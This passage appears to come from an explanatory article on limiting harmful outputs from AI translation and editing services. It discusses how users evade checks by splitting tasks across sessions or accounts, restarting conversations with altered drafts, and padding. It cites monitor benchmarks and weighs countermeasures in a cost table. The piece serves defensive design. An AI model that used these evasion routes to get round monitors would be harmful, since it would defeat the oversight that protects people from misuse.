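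The developer should store the first draft outside the model so that later versions can be compared with it. OpenAI's Model Spec explained that ChatGPT may shorten a conversation that has become too long for the model to process. The first draft could then be missing from the model's input. Even if the developer stores the draft, the manager could start a new conversation at each step and present the latest version as an original. Ten one-step conversations would again allow a rise of 0.5 unless the developer compares texts across the whole account.

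This comparison can also be unfair to people who revise their own work. A playwright might add a threat to the third draft and then ask the model to correct the grammar. The output is more harmful than the first draft, but the model didn't add the harm. The baseline should include everything the user has written and leave out anything the model wrote. It's easy to tell the two apart within one conversation, but when a user pastes in a draft from elsewhere, the distinction depends on their honesty about who wrote it.

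### One task in many sessions

All of these checks depend on the developer being able to see the whole task. Suppose a long manual exceeds the hard ceiling, but no single page does. A model would refuse to translate the manual in one request but might translate it page by page in separate sessions.

Splitting a faithful translation this way evades only the ceiling. The translation still meets the input-relative limit, because the joined pages are no more harmful than the joined source. A user can also hide that they are preparing an assembled source by asking for the fragments separately and combining them later. In both cases, the developer has to apply the ceiling to everything an account has received on a subject, as well as to each output.

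Job fraud shows why judging one conversation at a time isn't enough. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who wanted remote jobs under false identities and asked for ordinary help with cover letters and interview questions. When Isak and Dressman tested detectors in *Magnet* (2026), judging each session alone caught 44.6% of harmful cases, while pooling each user's sessions caught 75.0%. Their method looks for combinations that experts have listed in advance, so it can't recognize kinds of harm nobody has listed.

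Timing is another difficulty. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 records of AI agents at work. Some records contained harmful tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated these records from harmless ones with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

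But all the monitors were poor at recognizing when the harm began in divided tasks. The researchers counted the first flag only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the action that achieved the goal. For the manual, a flag on the first page might stop someone who wants only the table of contents, and a flag after the last page would come too late. The benchmark used simulated tools and one model to play the agent, so results for real translation services could differ.

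A monitor can always catch more misuse by flagging more people. Pramod and colleagues therefore compared catch rates while allowing each monitor to flag no more than 10% of harmless records. That cap would be far too high for a large service, which could wrongly flag up to 100,000 of every million honest conversations. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a cap of about 1% and found that all ten policies tested either failed to stop attackers whose accounts couldn't be linked or blocked too many honest requests.

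Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts, but they exclude people who have no suitable documents or who need to stay anonymous. For example, an asylum applicant who needs a threatening message translated could lack documents and also need anonymity.

### What the countermeasures cost

Each countermeasure answers some of these tactics and burdens some honest users.

| Countermeasure | What it stops | Cost to honest users | What it still misses |
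|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | The gravest outputs, whatever the user claims about the source | Refuses moderators, historians and analysts who need the gravest texts | Diluted texts, tasks split into milder pieces, and all harm below the ceiling |
| Limit per category | Padding from a different category | Blocks faithful outputs when a classifier puts the same threat in different categories in two languages | Padding from the same category |
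| Limit per element | Extreme padding, and harmful additions in long texts | Makes answers slower and more expensive, and can block loose but faithful wording | Harmful combinations of facts, and more convenient formats |
| Comparison with the first source | Small increases over many steps | Requires storing drafts, and can blame the model for the user's own changes | New conversations that start from an altered draft |
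| Check for anything the source doesn't support | Filled gaps, and new substance in "polished" or "extended" texts | Blocks helpful additions, such as a missing safety warning | More persuasive wording, and invented sources |
| Monitoring of accounts | Split tasks and restarted conversations | Reduces privacy, and can cast suspicion on people who handle harmful texts for a living | Multiple accounts, other companies' models and unfamiliar kinds of harm |

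The check for unsupported content is the easiest to make less burdensome. If it applies only to harmful additions, the model can still add a warning about undercooked beans. The check then largely duplicates a per-element limit, so a developer doesn't need both.

Account monitoring is harder to make fair because some honest work looks much like gaming. A translator preparing evidence for a terrorism trial may submit hundreds of pages of propaganda in small portions over several weeks. An automatic block based on volume or subject would stop the translator as well as the propagandist. A harm score that rises above the first source's score is better evidence of misuse, since a faithful translator has no reason to make the text more harmful.

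Someone who splits up a dangerous manual and has every page translated faithfully won't produce that rise either. To distinguish this person from the court translator, the developer needs information from outside the text, such as confirmation from the court.
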